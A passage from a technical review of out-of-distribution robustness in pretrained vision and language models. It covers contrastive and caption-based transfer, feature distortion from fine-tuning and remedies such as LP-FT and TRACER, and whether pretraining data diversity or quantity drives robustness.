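With two equal clusters, a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, the bound is 0.02 × 0.5/0.49, or about 0.02. In the original theory, the number of features had to grow with the number of clusters in the graph, which can be exponentially larger. HaoChen and Ma also tested ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and found that it could implement only a small number of clusters.

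*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the data don't meet a certain diversity condition, contrastive training can't recover their underlying structure, however many examples it uses, unless the network's design restricts the possible solutions.

HaoChen and Ma's theorem and the bit example both concern tests on the pretraining distribution. For transfer between domains, they suggest that two networks could learn different features from the same graph, and that a classifier trained on source labels might work in the target domain with one network's features but not the other's.

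### Captions as links

CLIP's training pairs each image with its caption instead of another augmentation of the same image. The same mathematics applies if we treat two images as linked when they could have the same caption. A sketch and a photo both captioned "a clock" are linked, even if no crop or color change would make them look alike.

Suppose we train on the same four images, but with a version of the spectral loss that compares images with captions. All captions are accurate, and 70% name only the class, 10% only the domain and 20% both. Each pattern's eigenvalue is now a quarter of the share of captions that reveal its sign, which gives 0.9/4 = 0.225 for class, 0.3/4 = 0.075 for domain and 0.2/4 = 0.05 for the mixed pattern. A network with three features keeps the class and domain patterns and drops the mixed one, so labels transfer from sketches to photos.

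Shen and colleagues' estimates for CLIP on DomainNet are consistent with this account. Classifiers built on CLIP confused two domains of the same class 4.6% of the time, two classes in the same domain 1.4% of the time, and groups that differed in both 0.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that captions may contain more information about the class than about the domain. But they had fine-tuned the model to make these distinctions, so the estimates are only indirect evidence about CLIP's pretraining.

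Captions can link only images in the pretraining data, which may help explain why CLIP models trained only on natural photos did much worse on sketches. Very detailed captions can also remove links. If every caption names both class and domain, as in "a sketch of a clock," no sketch shares a caption with a photo, and the class and mixed eigenvalues are equal. Transfer then depends on whether the text network gives similar features to "a sketch of a clock" and "a photo of a clock," which the graph doesn't determine.

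## How can fine-tuning undo the benefit of pretraining?

Fine-tuning a good pretrained model on day photos can make it less accurate on night photos, even as its accuracy on day photos rises. Kumar and colleagues explain why using a model small enough to work through by hand.

### Two layers that stop fitting together

The model has two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and the last layer v weighs them, so the prediction is v·Bx. Fine-tuning trains both layers on the squared error. For one training example with label y, the gradients are:

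gradient for B = 2 · (v·Bx − y) · v xᵀ

gradient for v = 2 · (v·Bx − y) · Bx

The first gradient is a multiple of xᵀ, so B changes only in directions spanned by the training inputs. If an input u is orthogonal to all of them, fine-tuning leaves its features Bu unchanged. But all inputs share the last layer v, so the prediction for u still changes whenever v does.

In a simple example, each input has two coordinates, and the model computes a single feature from them. The correct label is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature weights b = (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.707, 0.707). Multiplying this feature by √2 gives the correct label for every input. All the fine-tuning inputs lie on the first axis, such as (1, 0) with the label 1, and the last-layer weight v starts at 0.

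Linear probing keeps b fixed and learns v = √2 ≈ 1.414, the only value that fits the training data. At the unseen input (0, 1), it correctly predicts 1.414 × 0.707 ≈ 1.

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ but leaves b₂ at 0.707. At each moment v grows in proportion to b₁, and b₁ grows in proportion to v, so their squares grow at the same rate. The difference between the squared norms of the two layers therefore never changes, and since b₂ is fixed, neither does v² − b₁². It starts at 0 − ½. Training ends when v·b₁ = 1, which gives:

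v² − 1/v² = −½, so v ≈ 0.884 and b₁ ≈ 1.13

The fine-tuned model fits the training data perfectly, but at (0, 1) it predicts 0.884 × 0.707 ≈ 0.62. Because b₁ grew during fine-tuning, the model fit the labels with a smaller v. But b₂ had not grown, so a correct prediction at (0, 1) still required v to reach 1.414. Stopping training sooner wouldn't help, because v rises steadily from 0 and never comes near that value.

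The same calculation works for other starting values of v. The correct prediction is 1 at both inputs.

| Starting last-layer weight | Final last-layer weight | Final feature weights | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | (1.13, 0.71) | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.13 | (0.88, 0.71) | 1 | 0.80 |
| √2 (from linear probing) | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.94 | (0.52, 0.71) | 1 | 1.37 |

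Fine-tuning can't distort a one-layer model in this way, because the model's predictions outside the training directions depend only on weights that fine-tuning doesn't change, as in the theorem on logistic regression. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for a one-layer image encoder trained to match frozen text features. Distortion needs a second trainable layer that takes both the changed and the unchanged features as input.

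### A lower bound on the damage

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for k features. The true rule is y = v\*·B\*x, and the pretrained features B₀ differ from B\* by at most ε after the best rotation. The training inputs span only a subspace, while the test inputs vary in every direction. Then at every moment of fine-tuning:

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

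Here σ is the mean squared size of the test inputs in the direction where they vary least, and w\* = B\*ᵀv\* gives the true weights on the inputs. The angle θ is the largest angle between the space of pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The bound requires cos θ to be above zero, so that every feature also responds to some missing direction. Finally, φ measures how wrong the last layer is at the start:

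φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|

Fine-tuning that starts from a poor last layer leaves some error outside the training directions, no matter when it stops. In the two-axis example with σ = 1, the formula gives a minimum error of about 0.24, and the actual root-mean-square error at the end of training is 0.38.

The proof works like the example. The model can do well in the missing directions, where the features haven't changed, only if v comes close to v\*. But the difference between the layers is conserved, so v can't move that far without changing the features in the training directions, which causes errors there.

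Because ε enters with a minus sign, the theorem guarantees nothing when the pretrained features are poor. Fine-tuning may then be the better choice, since it can repair them. Even with fairly good features, fine-tuning does better in-distribution. The paper proves that linear probing generally leaves some in-distribution error when the features are imperfect, while fine-tuning can fit the training directions exactly.

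The bound also suggests a remedy, which is to train the last layer by linear probing first, so that φ should be small when full fine-tuning begins. Kumar and colleagues call this two-step method LP-FT. They prove that it has no OOD error when the pretrained features are perfect, but in that case probing already fits the data and the second step changes nothing. They could not prove an upper bound on the error for imperfect features, so the evidence for LP-FT is mainly experimental.

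### Results on ten shifts

The experiments used six training sets and ten shifted test sets. The pretrained models were CLIP and networks trained by contrastive methods.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The results differ widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. STL is another dataset of small photos with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 is a close replica of the CIFAR-10 test set. ImageNet-A contains natural photos chosen because they are hard for standard classifiers.

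| Test set | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, trained on sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% | +24.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% | +18.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% | +17.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% | +5.9 |
| Satellite images from other continents | 32.0% | 36.6% | +4.6 |
| Living-17 | 77.8% | 82.2% | +4.4 |
| STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7% | 63.2% | +2.5 |
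| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5% | 69.7% | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | −9.6 |

The first three rows account for most of the 7-point average advantage. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was also 5 points worse in-distribution, perhaps because the training set has only about 20,000 images. Part of the out-of-distribution gap on DomainNet may therefore have little to do with the shift.

Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the two test sets that closely replicate the training distribution. This fits the theory, because such images contain few directions that the training data lack. Fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were weaker. On Living-17, with a contrastive model 10 points less accurate on ImageNet than the usual one, fine-tuning reached 71% OOD accuracy, compared with 66% for linear probing.

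LP-FT had the highest ID accuracy on five of the six training sets and, allowing for variation between runs, matched or beat both other methods on all ten shifts. Higher ID accuracy doesn't fully explain its advantage on the shifts. At points in CIFAR-10 training where both models had an ID accuracy of 97.2%, the LP-FT model scored 90.2% on STL and the fine-tuned model scored 81.8%.

But LP-FT didn't always preserve as much OOD accuracy as linear probing. With a CLIP vision transformer on Living-17, OOD accuracy was 87.6% with linear probing, 86.1% with LP-FT and 81.5% with fine-tuning.

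### Did the features move as predicted?

To test this explanation, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved during fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning on Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. With LP-FT, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five training sets and both methods, ID features moved farther in every comparison except ordinary fine-tuning on satellite images.

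On Living-17, OOD features moved less than ID features, as the theory predicts, but they still moved 89% as far. In the two-layer model, features orthogonal to the training data don't move at all, so real OOD images evidently share most of the directions that fine-tuning changes. The much smaller movement under LP-FT is stronger evidence that a poor starting last layer causes the change, although LP-FT also tended to work best with lower learning rates, which would reduce movement too.

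The theory's prediction about early stopping mostly held. Using the OOD test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point raised accuracy to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing. The satellite images were again the only dataset where fine-tuning did better, with 40.2% against 37.1% for probing.

### Probing first may only delay the damage

The perfect-feature case leaves out the main reason to fine-tune, which is that the task needs something the pretrained features lack. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a task that needs exactly one new feature. Inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, and the label is a sum of m + 1 neurons:

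y = Σ max(0, wᵢ\*·x)

Pretraining has already found the first m weight vectors. The last neuron starts with a very small weight vector in a random direction.

In this setting, linear probing gives the wrong last layer even with unlimited data. The correct weight on each old feature is 1, but the probe uses larger weights to compensate for the missing feature, which is correlated with the old ones because all the features are positive on average. If the features are orthogonal and m = 20, the probe's optimal weights on the old features are about 4% too large. When full fine-tuning then starts to learn the missing feature, the last layer has to readjust, and the old features change too. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT delays distortion but doesn't prevent it.

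Their alternative is two-timescale fine-tuning, which gives the last layer a much higher learning rate than the earlier layers. The two-axis example shows why this should help. If the last layer learns r times as fast, the conserved quantity becomes v²/r − b₁², and the prediction at (0, 1) changes as follows:

| Learning rate of the last layer, relative to the features | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|
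| Equal | 0.62 |
| 10 times | 0.87 |
| 100 times | 0.98 |
| Infinitely higher | 1 |

If the last layer has a higher learning rate than the rest of the network, it can fit the labels before the features change much. Kumar and colleagues tried a learning rate 10 times higher for the last layer on Living-17. This raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, still below the 82.6% reached by linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT).

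Fine-tuning has to learn a new feature without losing the old ones. Boursier and Flammarion show that this is possible when the unused neuron starts with small weights. When the last layer is always optimal for the current features, each neuron's weight vector keeps its length and only rotates, at a speed proportional to 1/length². A tiny vector therefore rotates far faster than the pretrained ones. In the limit where the last layer learns infinitely fast and the unused neuron's initial weights approach zero, the old features stay fixed while the new one turns toward its target.

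Their main theorem describes this limit. It assumes that the true features are orthogonal and of length 1, that m is large enough, and that d is at least a constant times m²·log(1/δ). With a number of examples n proportional to d + log(1/δ), the cosine of the angle between the new feature and its target satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ:

cosine ≥ 1 − e^(−c(t − Cm)) for all times t ≥ Cm

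Here c and C are constants. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with m, whereas learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples. The delay of Cm occurs because the new neuron has little influence until the old ones stop compensating for it.

In a simulation with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 training examples, every method except linear probing reached almost zero training error. LP-FT did well at first, then its test error rose. Its distortion, measured by fitting a new last layer to the original pretraining task, ended up about the same as that of ordinary fine-tuning. Two-timescale fine-tuning caused almost no distortion and had much lower test error, but took many more passes through the data.

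This is a different kind of distortion from the one in the two-axis example. With 4,000 Gaussian inputs in 500 dimensions, the training data span every direction. But the network has 10,500 weights in its first layer, so the examples don't determine them all. The tests used new inputs from the training distribution, but the theorem matters for distribution shift because a model that recovers every true feature is correct on any input, as long as the labeling rule stays the same. The theorem doesn't cover tasks that require several new features or small corrections to old ones.

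### Holding the model in place

Another approach adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The simplest version, L2-SP, penalizes the squared distance between the new and old weights. It worked very well in Boursier and Flammarion's simulation, where the ideal solution leaves the first-layer weights unchanged and the penalty applied only to that layer. It works less well on large image models.

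Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared methods for fine-tuning a CLIP vision transformer on ImageNet. The last column shows average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch. Self-distillation penalizes differences between the model's outputs and those of a "teacher," an earlier or averaged version of the same model.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
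| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| L2-SP | 82.9% | 57.3% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 82.1% | 59.4% |
| Self-distillation from the pretrained model | 82.1% | 59.6% |
| FLYP (fine-tuning with CLIP's own image-text loss) | 82.7% | 60.6% |
| CaRot (self-distillation from a recent average) | 83.2% | 64.0% |
| TRACER (self-distillation from an average over all of training) | 82.8% | 65.5% |

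A fixed pretrained teacher keeps pulling the model away from the best solution for the new task. A teacher that averages mostly recent weights soon becomes almost identical to the model, so the penalty fades. TRACER addresses both problems by using an average that gives extra emphasis to weights from the beginning and end of training, which keeps the teacher different enough from the model for the penalty to have an effect. With TRACER, the features in every layer remained very similar to the pretrained ones, while ordinary fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most.

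The averages again hide large differences between shifts. Compared with no fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning gained 11 points on ImageNet-V2 but lost 9 on ImageNet-R and 11 on ImageNet-A. TRACER gained on all four sets, but half of its total improvement came from ImageNet-V2, where ordinary fine-tuning gained almost as much.

The training recipe also matters. Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP model had the same architecture as the one here but averaged only about 48% on these four sets, 9 points lower. Better settings for ordinary fine-tuning may therefore produce some of the gain that LP-FT showed in the earlier comparison.

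*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalties on changes in weights, features or outputs don't help consistently across CLIP architectures. TRACER's results fit this. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it averaged 42.7% on five shifted sets, the same as CaRot and FLYP and only a point above LP-FT.

Yuan and colleagues argue that small changes in weights or features can cause large changes in predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so a penalty should apply directly to those predictions. Because OOD images aren't available during fine-tuning, they use heavily augmented training images instead. One penalty term keeps the model's outputs on these images close to the pretrained model's, and another keeps its predictions consistent between each image and its augmented version. The first term can protect the model only against shifts that resemble the augmentations,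 as with targeted augmentation for wildlife photos.

Distance from the pretrained weights is still a useful warning sign. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that moved CLIP's weights further tended to preserve less of its original accuracy without task training (correlation −0.82). But several of those methods trained on adversarial images (images altered to fool the model), which may have caused both the movement and the loss. The paper's own method, which restricts weight changes to a small number of directions, raised ImageNet accuracy by 10.8 points, while OOD accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.0%.

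### Does the pretrained attention pattern matter?

When a method preserves only part of a pretrained model, it matters which part. One candidate in a vision transformer is attention, which determines how much each image patch draws on every other patch. Attention transfer trains a new network to copy a pretrained teacher's attention patterns while learning its own features from scratch. Earlier work found that these networks nearly match the ID accuracy of fine-tuned ones but are less robust.

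Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, tested whether attention patterns explain this gap, using small transformers and 100 ImageNet classes. The copying worked almost perfectly. By a standard measure of difference between distributions, the copied attention was 97 times closer to the teacher's than a fine-tuned model's was, even though that model started from the teacher's weights.

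Only the less robust networks had kept the attention patterns. Much of the difference in robustness also depended on training time. Ponnock measured robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, which differs from effective robustness. When training stopped because ID accuracy had leveled off, the gaps in this ratio for three random seeds were 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018. After the full training schedule, they were 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011.

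Ponnock added a penalty that made different patches attend to more varied parts of the image, but found no sign that this much-discussed property of attention affects robustness. The strongest penalty changed the property by half the difference between copied and fine-tuned attention, with no detectable change in robustness at matched ID accuracy. With three seeds per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

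Ponnock considers the results consistent with any remaining deficit being in the features, but a comparison with training from scratch complicates this interpretation. The average ratio was 0.419 for networks trained without a teacher, 0.489 for fully trained attention copies, and 0.494 for fine-tuned models. By this measure, copying attention produced most of the improvement, perhaps because it helped the networks learn better features. Fine-tuned models kept their advantage after their own attention had drifted, so preserving the original attention pattern doesn't seem necessary once a model has good features.

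### Mixing later data into pretraining

These remedies all change fine-tuning, but Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) changed pretraining instead, in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained language models in three stages, for example on general web text, then on text about music, then on chemistry. The last stage usually damages what the model learned in the second. The music text is out-of-distribution relative to the chemistry data, so this is another case of fine-tuning harming performance outside its own data.

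The researchers mixed between 0% and 100% of the music text into the web text used for pretraining, then trained every model on the music text until it stopped improving. At that point, all the models had nearly the same loss on new music text. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music text during pretraining had lower loss on new music text.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total. To keep the amount equal, a second experiment gave every model exactly one pass through that text, divided between pretraining and the second stage. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best performance right after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better performance after the chemistry stage.

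The explanation uses another two-layer linear model, which learns only features whose signal is strong enough. Suppose a feature useful only for music has strength β in the music data. If music makes up a share α of the pretraining mixture, the feature's strength in the mixture is αβ, and the model learns it during pretraining if αβ exceeds a threshold. If the mixture contains no music, the feature's strength is zero. In this model, a feature that is completely absent at the start of the second stage stays absent, so the second stage can fit the music data only by changing features that other tasks also use. The chemistry stage then overwrites those changes.

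The gradient never changes a music-specific feature during the chemistry stage, because the chemistry data contain no inputs in its direction. In the two-axis example, leaving one direction unchanged caused an error because it shared a last-layer weight with the direction that changed. Here the layers are aligned so that each feature has its own last-layer weight, and the chemistry stage changes neither the music feature's direction nor its weight. Whether unused features remain useful after fine-tuning therefore depends on how much of the last layer they share with the features that change.

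Feng and colleagues saw the benefit in all four task combinations they tried with 135-million-parameter models, including some where the second stage taught the model to follow instructions. They found a similar pattern at a billion parameters. Adding 1% general web text to the second stage, or randomly switching off parts of the network during it, helped the smaller models further. The experiments measured loss on held-out text. Their final stage always used ordinary supervised training, so they don't show whether early exposure also protects a model during reinforcement learning.

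## Is it diversity that helps, or the amount of data?

Diverse datasets are usually also large, so it is hard to tell which property makes pretrained models robust. Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers gave answers that seem to conflict. Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its diverse training distribution. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that training on a combination of data sources can produce a less robust model than training on the best source alone. Ramanujan and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining data mattered most, and that several kinds of diversity made no difference.

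### Changing the source of the data

CLIP differs from ordinary image classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues considered five of them as possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of the training set, the captions used in training, the written class descriptions used in testing, and the contrastive loss. There was already evidence against size, because Miller and colleagues had found that more data of the same kind moves models along the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy.

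To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained one model on the photos with this text and another on the same photos with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend under most distribution shifts, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

They then used YFCC, a set of 15 million Flickr images. Training CLIP on this set does make it more robust. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on YFCC. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although it used no language model. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness.

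These experiments show that the source of the images matters, but not that diversity is the reason, since ImageNet and YFCC differ in many other ways.

Nguyen and colleagues compared six sources of training data, each with between 5 and 15 million image-text pairs. None was best under every shift. Stock photos from Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet Sketch, while images from Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNet-V2, models trained on all six sources fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy.

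The researchers then mixed YFCC with LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from each source had a trend line between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from just one. Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the smaller mixture, so doubling the data did not offset the effect of mixing.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Let θ be the average direction that separates two classes in the training data, and let u_ID and u_OOD be the corresponding directions in the two test sets. On the probit scale, the line relating ID to OOD accuracy then has the slope:

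slope = constant · (u_OOD·θ) / (u_ID·θ)

Mixing two sources averages their directions, which averages the numerators and denominators separately. Suppose the constant is 1 and the fraction is 0.6/1 for one source and 0.8/1 for the other. An equal mixture has a slope of (0.6 + 0.8)/(1 + 1) = 0.7. At an ID accuracy of 93.3%, the OOD accuracies are 81.6% for the worse source, 85.3% for the mixture and 88.5% for the better source. As long as the denominators are positive, the mixture's slope cannot lie outside the range of the two sources' slopes.

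A linear classifier has only one direction, so training it on several sources produces a compromise between them. A neural network could in principle learn different features from each source and use them all, but the CLIP models also behaved like compromises. Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model gave results on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture.

The dilution is measured against the best source for a particular shift. No source was best for every shift, so a mixture may still be sensible when nobody knows which shift to expect.

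### Counting images, classes and subclasses

Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained standard networks on labeled images, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 wildlife photos from iWildCam, and measured effective robustness on photos from unseen cameras. They varied one property of the pretraining data at a time.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 1,000 classes | 5,000 images were no better than training from scratch, 25,000 were clearly better, and more helped further |
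| Four times as many classes, or four times as many images per class | 60,000 or 300,000 images in total | None |
| 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each of 16 classes | Total images and labels | None |
| Animal classes or object classes | About 600,000 images | None |
| ImageNet or iNaturalist | 150,000 images | Almost none |
| Photos or computer-generated fractals | Number of images | Fractals helped much less, but more than no pretraining |
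| Number of labels, from 1,000 down to 5 | The images | Gradual loss, but five labels still beat training from scratch |

The result for object classes is surprising, because the fine-tuning task involves only animals. Few of the object photos probably contained animals, since only 1.1% of a checked sample had both object and animal labels. The researchers suggest that any sufficiently varied set of classes teaches a network useful invariances. This fits Miller and colleagues' conjecture about camera angles, since photos of chairs vary in viewpoint too.

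Images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, worked as well as real photos with 150,000 images but slightly worse with 1.2 million. The researchers suspect the generated images lacked variety, because the objects tended to be centered and the scenes uncluttered.

The benefit of quantity also leveled off. After fine-tuning on iWildCam, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million pairs lay on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Without fine-tuning, CLIP models trained on 10, 50 and 100 million pairs from one source followed nearly the same trends on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet Sketch.

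Even below a million images, the experiment doesn't fully separate quantity from variety, because a larger random sample also contains more distinct photos. If one photo in 1,000 shows an animal at dusk, a sample of 5,000 contains about five such photos and a sample of 25,000 about 25. Repeating the smaller sample five times would give the same number of images but no new scenes. The results therefore show that the number of classes or subclasses is a poor measure of useful variety for this task, but variety itself may still matter.

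The finding that the amount of data matters more than the labels may also be specific to iWildCam. Ramanujan and colleagues tested the pairs of domains in DomainNet and found that ImageNet pretraining gave no clear effective robustness for most of them. The main exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. For that pair, merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 232 removed nearly all the benefit of pretraining, but on iWildCam it caused only a slight loss. Pretraining on 25,000 images worked about as well as pretraining on 150,000, but both were far less effective than using the full dataset.

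### Adding other styles

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues varied the style of the training images while keeping the training set's size roughly constant. They started with about half a million captioned images, nearly all photos, and added images from DomainNet's five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They tested the model on 15 classes in one of these styles, and it had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. Every training set included photos of the tested classes.

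| Training data | Clip art | Sketches | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 20.3% | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| Photos and the four other styles | 27.4% | 30.1% | 4.8% |
| Photos and 330 other classes in the tested style | 17.1% | 19.2% | 2.0% |
| Photos, the four other styles and 330 other classes in the tested style | 27.6% | 28.1% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus the tested classes in the tested style | 36.6% | 44.3% | 51.5% |

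Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points even though the model never saw a DomainNet sketch. Clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles did little or slightly reduced accuracy. Other styles made almost no difference to accuracy on paintings, which was already 34.1% with photos alone.

Adding sketches of the 330 other classes lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. If every sketch in training belongs to one of those 330 classes, the model can learn to treat being a sketch as evidence for them. It may then classify a sketch of a lion as a tiger because training included sketches of tigers but not of lions.

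To test this, they replaced the added sketches with sketches of classes outside the 345 possible answers. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but a bias toward the classes it had seen as sketches could no longer lead it to a wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 36.9%. They also trained on both sets together and gradually removed the sketches of classes that were possible answers. Accuracy generally rose as they removed more.

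The original drop of two points is only slightly larger than the variation between runs (up to 1.4 points), and it didn't occur for clip art. The rise of nearly nine points is much stronger evidence for the shortcut. Ordinary classifiers showed the same pattern more clearly. Their accuracy was 27.4% without sketches, 22.2% with sketches of the other possible answers, and 30.1% with sketches of classes that were not possible answers.

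Even 36.9% is well below the 44.3% that the model reached after training on sketches of the tested classes. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of these sketches added, and it reached its maximum only when the researchers had added all of them.

The same experiments reproduced the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues had found. When the training data contained sketches of the tested classes, including other styles lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 44.3%. The total number of images was the same, so the other styles replaced more useful images. Accuracy fell in all five styles, though by less than a percentage point for clip art. Variety can therefore hurt when the training data already include the tested inputs, even though it can help when they don't.

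### Why doodles failed

A model trained on all the styles classified 50.7% of doodles correctly when its training data included doodles of the same classes, but only 1.7% when it didn't. The model had learned something about doodles, but could not combine this with what it had learned about other classes from photos and sketches.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion," which could lead the model to represent doodles separately from other images. When the researchers retrained the model with captions that named only the class, the final features of doodles and other images became more similar, as the connectivity account would suggest, but accuracy on unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

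They then looked inside the retrained network. For each class in each style, they identified the neurons with the largest effect on the answer and the strongest connections leading to them, which together form a circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits for doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for the same classes in other styles, compared with an average of 0.268 for the remaining styles. Doodles also had less similar features in the intermediate layers. The network seems to have processed doodles partly with separate circuits and features, which would work only for classes it had seen as doodles.

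The researchers found more feature sharing for styles where transfer worked better. Training on other styles increased the overlap between a class's most important features in different styles by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches.

This evidence is only correlational, because nobody forced the network to share circuits and then measured whether accuracy improved. Doodles look unlike other images, which could cause both the separate processing and the poor accuracy.

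### Reconciling the results

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "diversity." Ramanujan and colleagues varied the number and kind of classes within a collection of photos, while Kempf and colleagues varied the style of the images. When Ramanujan and colleagues also changed the images' general appearance by using fractals, robustness fell. An unfamiliar wildlife camera changes the viewpoint and background, which already vary within almost any large set of photos. A sketch removes color and texture, and adding photo classes, however many, is unlikely to teach a model to ignore them.

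Fine-tuning could also hide differences between sources. Before fine-tuning, CLIP models trained on YFCC and LAION had different trend lines on several ImageNet shifts. After fine-tuning on iWildCam, they lay on the same line. But the test had also changed from the ImageNet shifts to iWildCam, so it isn't clear that fine-tuning removed the difference. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretrained models still differed in their robustness to sketches after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which suggests that the source can still matter after fine-tuning. A direct test would be to take models trained on each of Nguyen and colleagues' six sources, fine-tune them on ImageNet, and compare them on sketches.

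Fine-tuning may also explain why the amount of data shifts the line in one study but not in others. For a CLIP model used without fine-tuning, more data from one source raises both ID and OOD accuracy, so the model moves along its line. A fine-tuned model gets much of its ID accuracy from the task's own data, so additional pretraining can improve OOD accuracy by more than the ID accuracy would predict.

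The kind of shift explains most of the remaining conflict. The clearest evidence comes from *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, which trained CLIP on 57 million images in each case:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of the photos replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

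Changing less than a quarter of the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions but barely changed it on natural photos. Adding more photos didn't close the gap between models trained only on photos and models trained on random web images. With training sets of 4 to 57 million images, the photo-only models were about 40% as accurate as the others on most rendition tests.

Photos still helped somewhat with learning about renditions. Models that started with more photos needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so more data in one domain can reduce the amount needed in another.

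Web data contain images very similar to the test images, which is a possible confound. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed 8.3 million such images from the training data. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, still well above the roughly 14% that its ImageNet accuracy would predict. Training data can evidently cover a style without containing near-copies of the test images.

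The styles in a larger dataset can also produce a gain that seems to come from its size. Before Kempf and colleagues added any other styles, accuracy on sketches was 19.6% when they started from half a million images and 48.3% when they started from a web dataset of about 10 million, which already contained many sketches. Adding the other styles then raised accuracy by 12 points with the smaller dataset but only 3 with the larger one.

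### Experiments that vary both

Several recent studies vary diversity and quantity separately, mostly with artificial data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested image models on new combinations of familiar concepts. Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. Using up to four times as much data from the same distribution narrowed the gap between familiar and new combinations, but the gap remained large.

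*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that generate images. Its experiments varied the fraction of possible combinations in the training data and the number of images per combination. The number of distinct combinations mattered more than the size of the dataset. Every individual value appeared somewhere in training, so the experiments tested factor coverage, like the earlier grid of shapes and colors.

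The share of combinations a model must see in training depends on how many exist. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), CLIP-style models learned to recognize objects in synthetic scenes, where each object was a combination of concepts. With 400 possible objects, the models had to see about half of them, or roughly 200, before they could recognize the rest accurately. With 2,500 or more, they began to generalize after seeing about 30%, which is a smaller share but a larger number of objects (about 750 or more).

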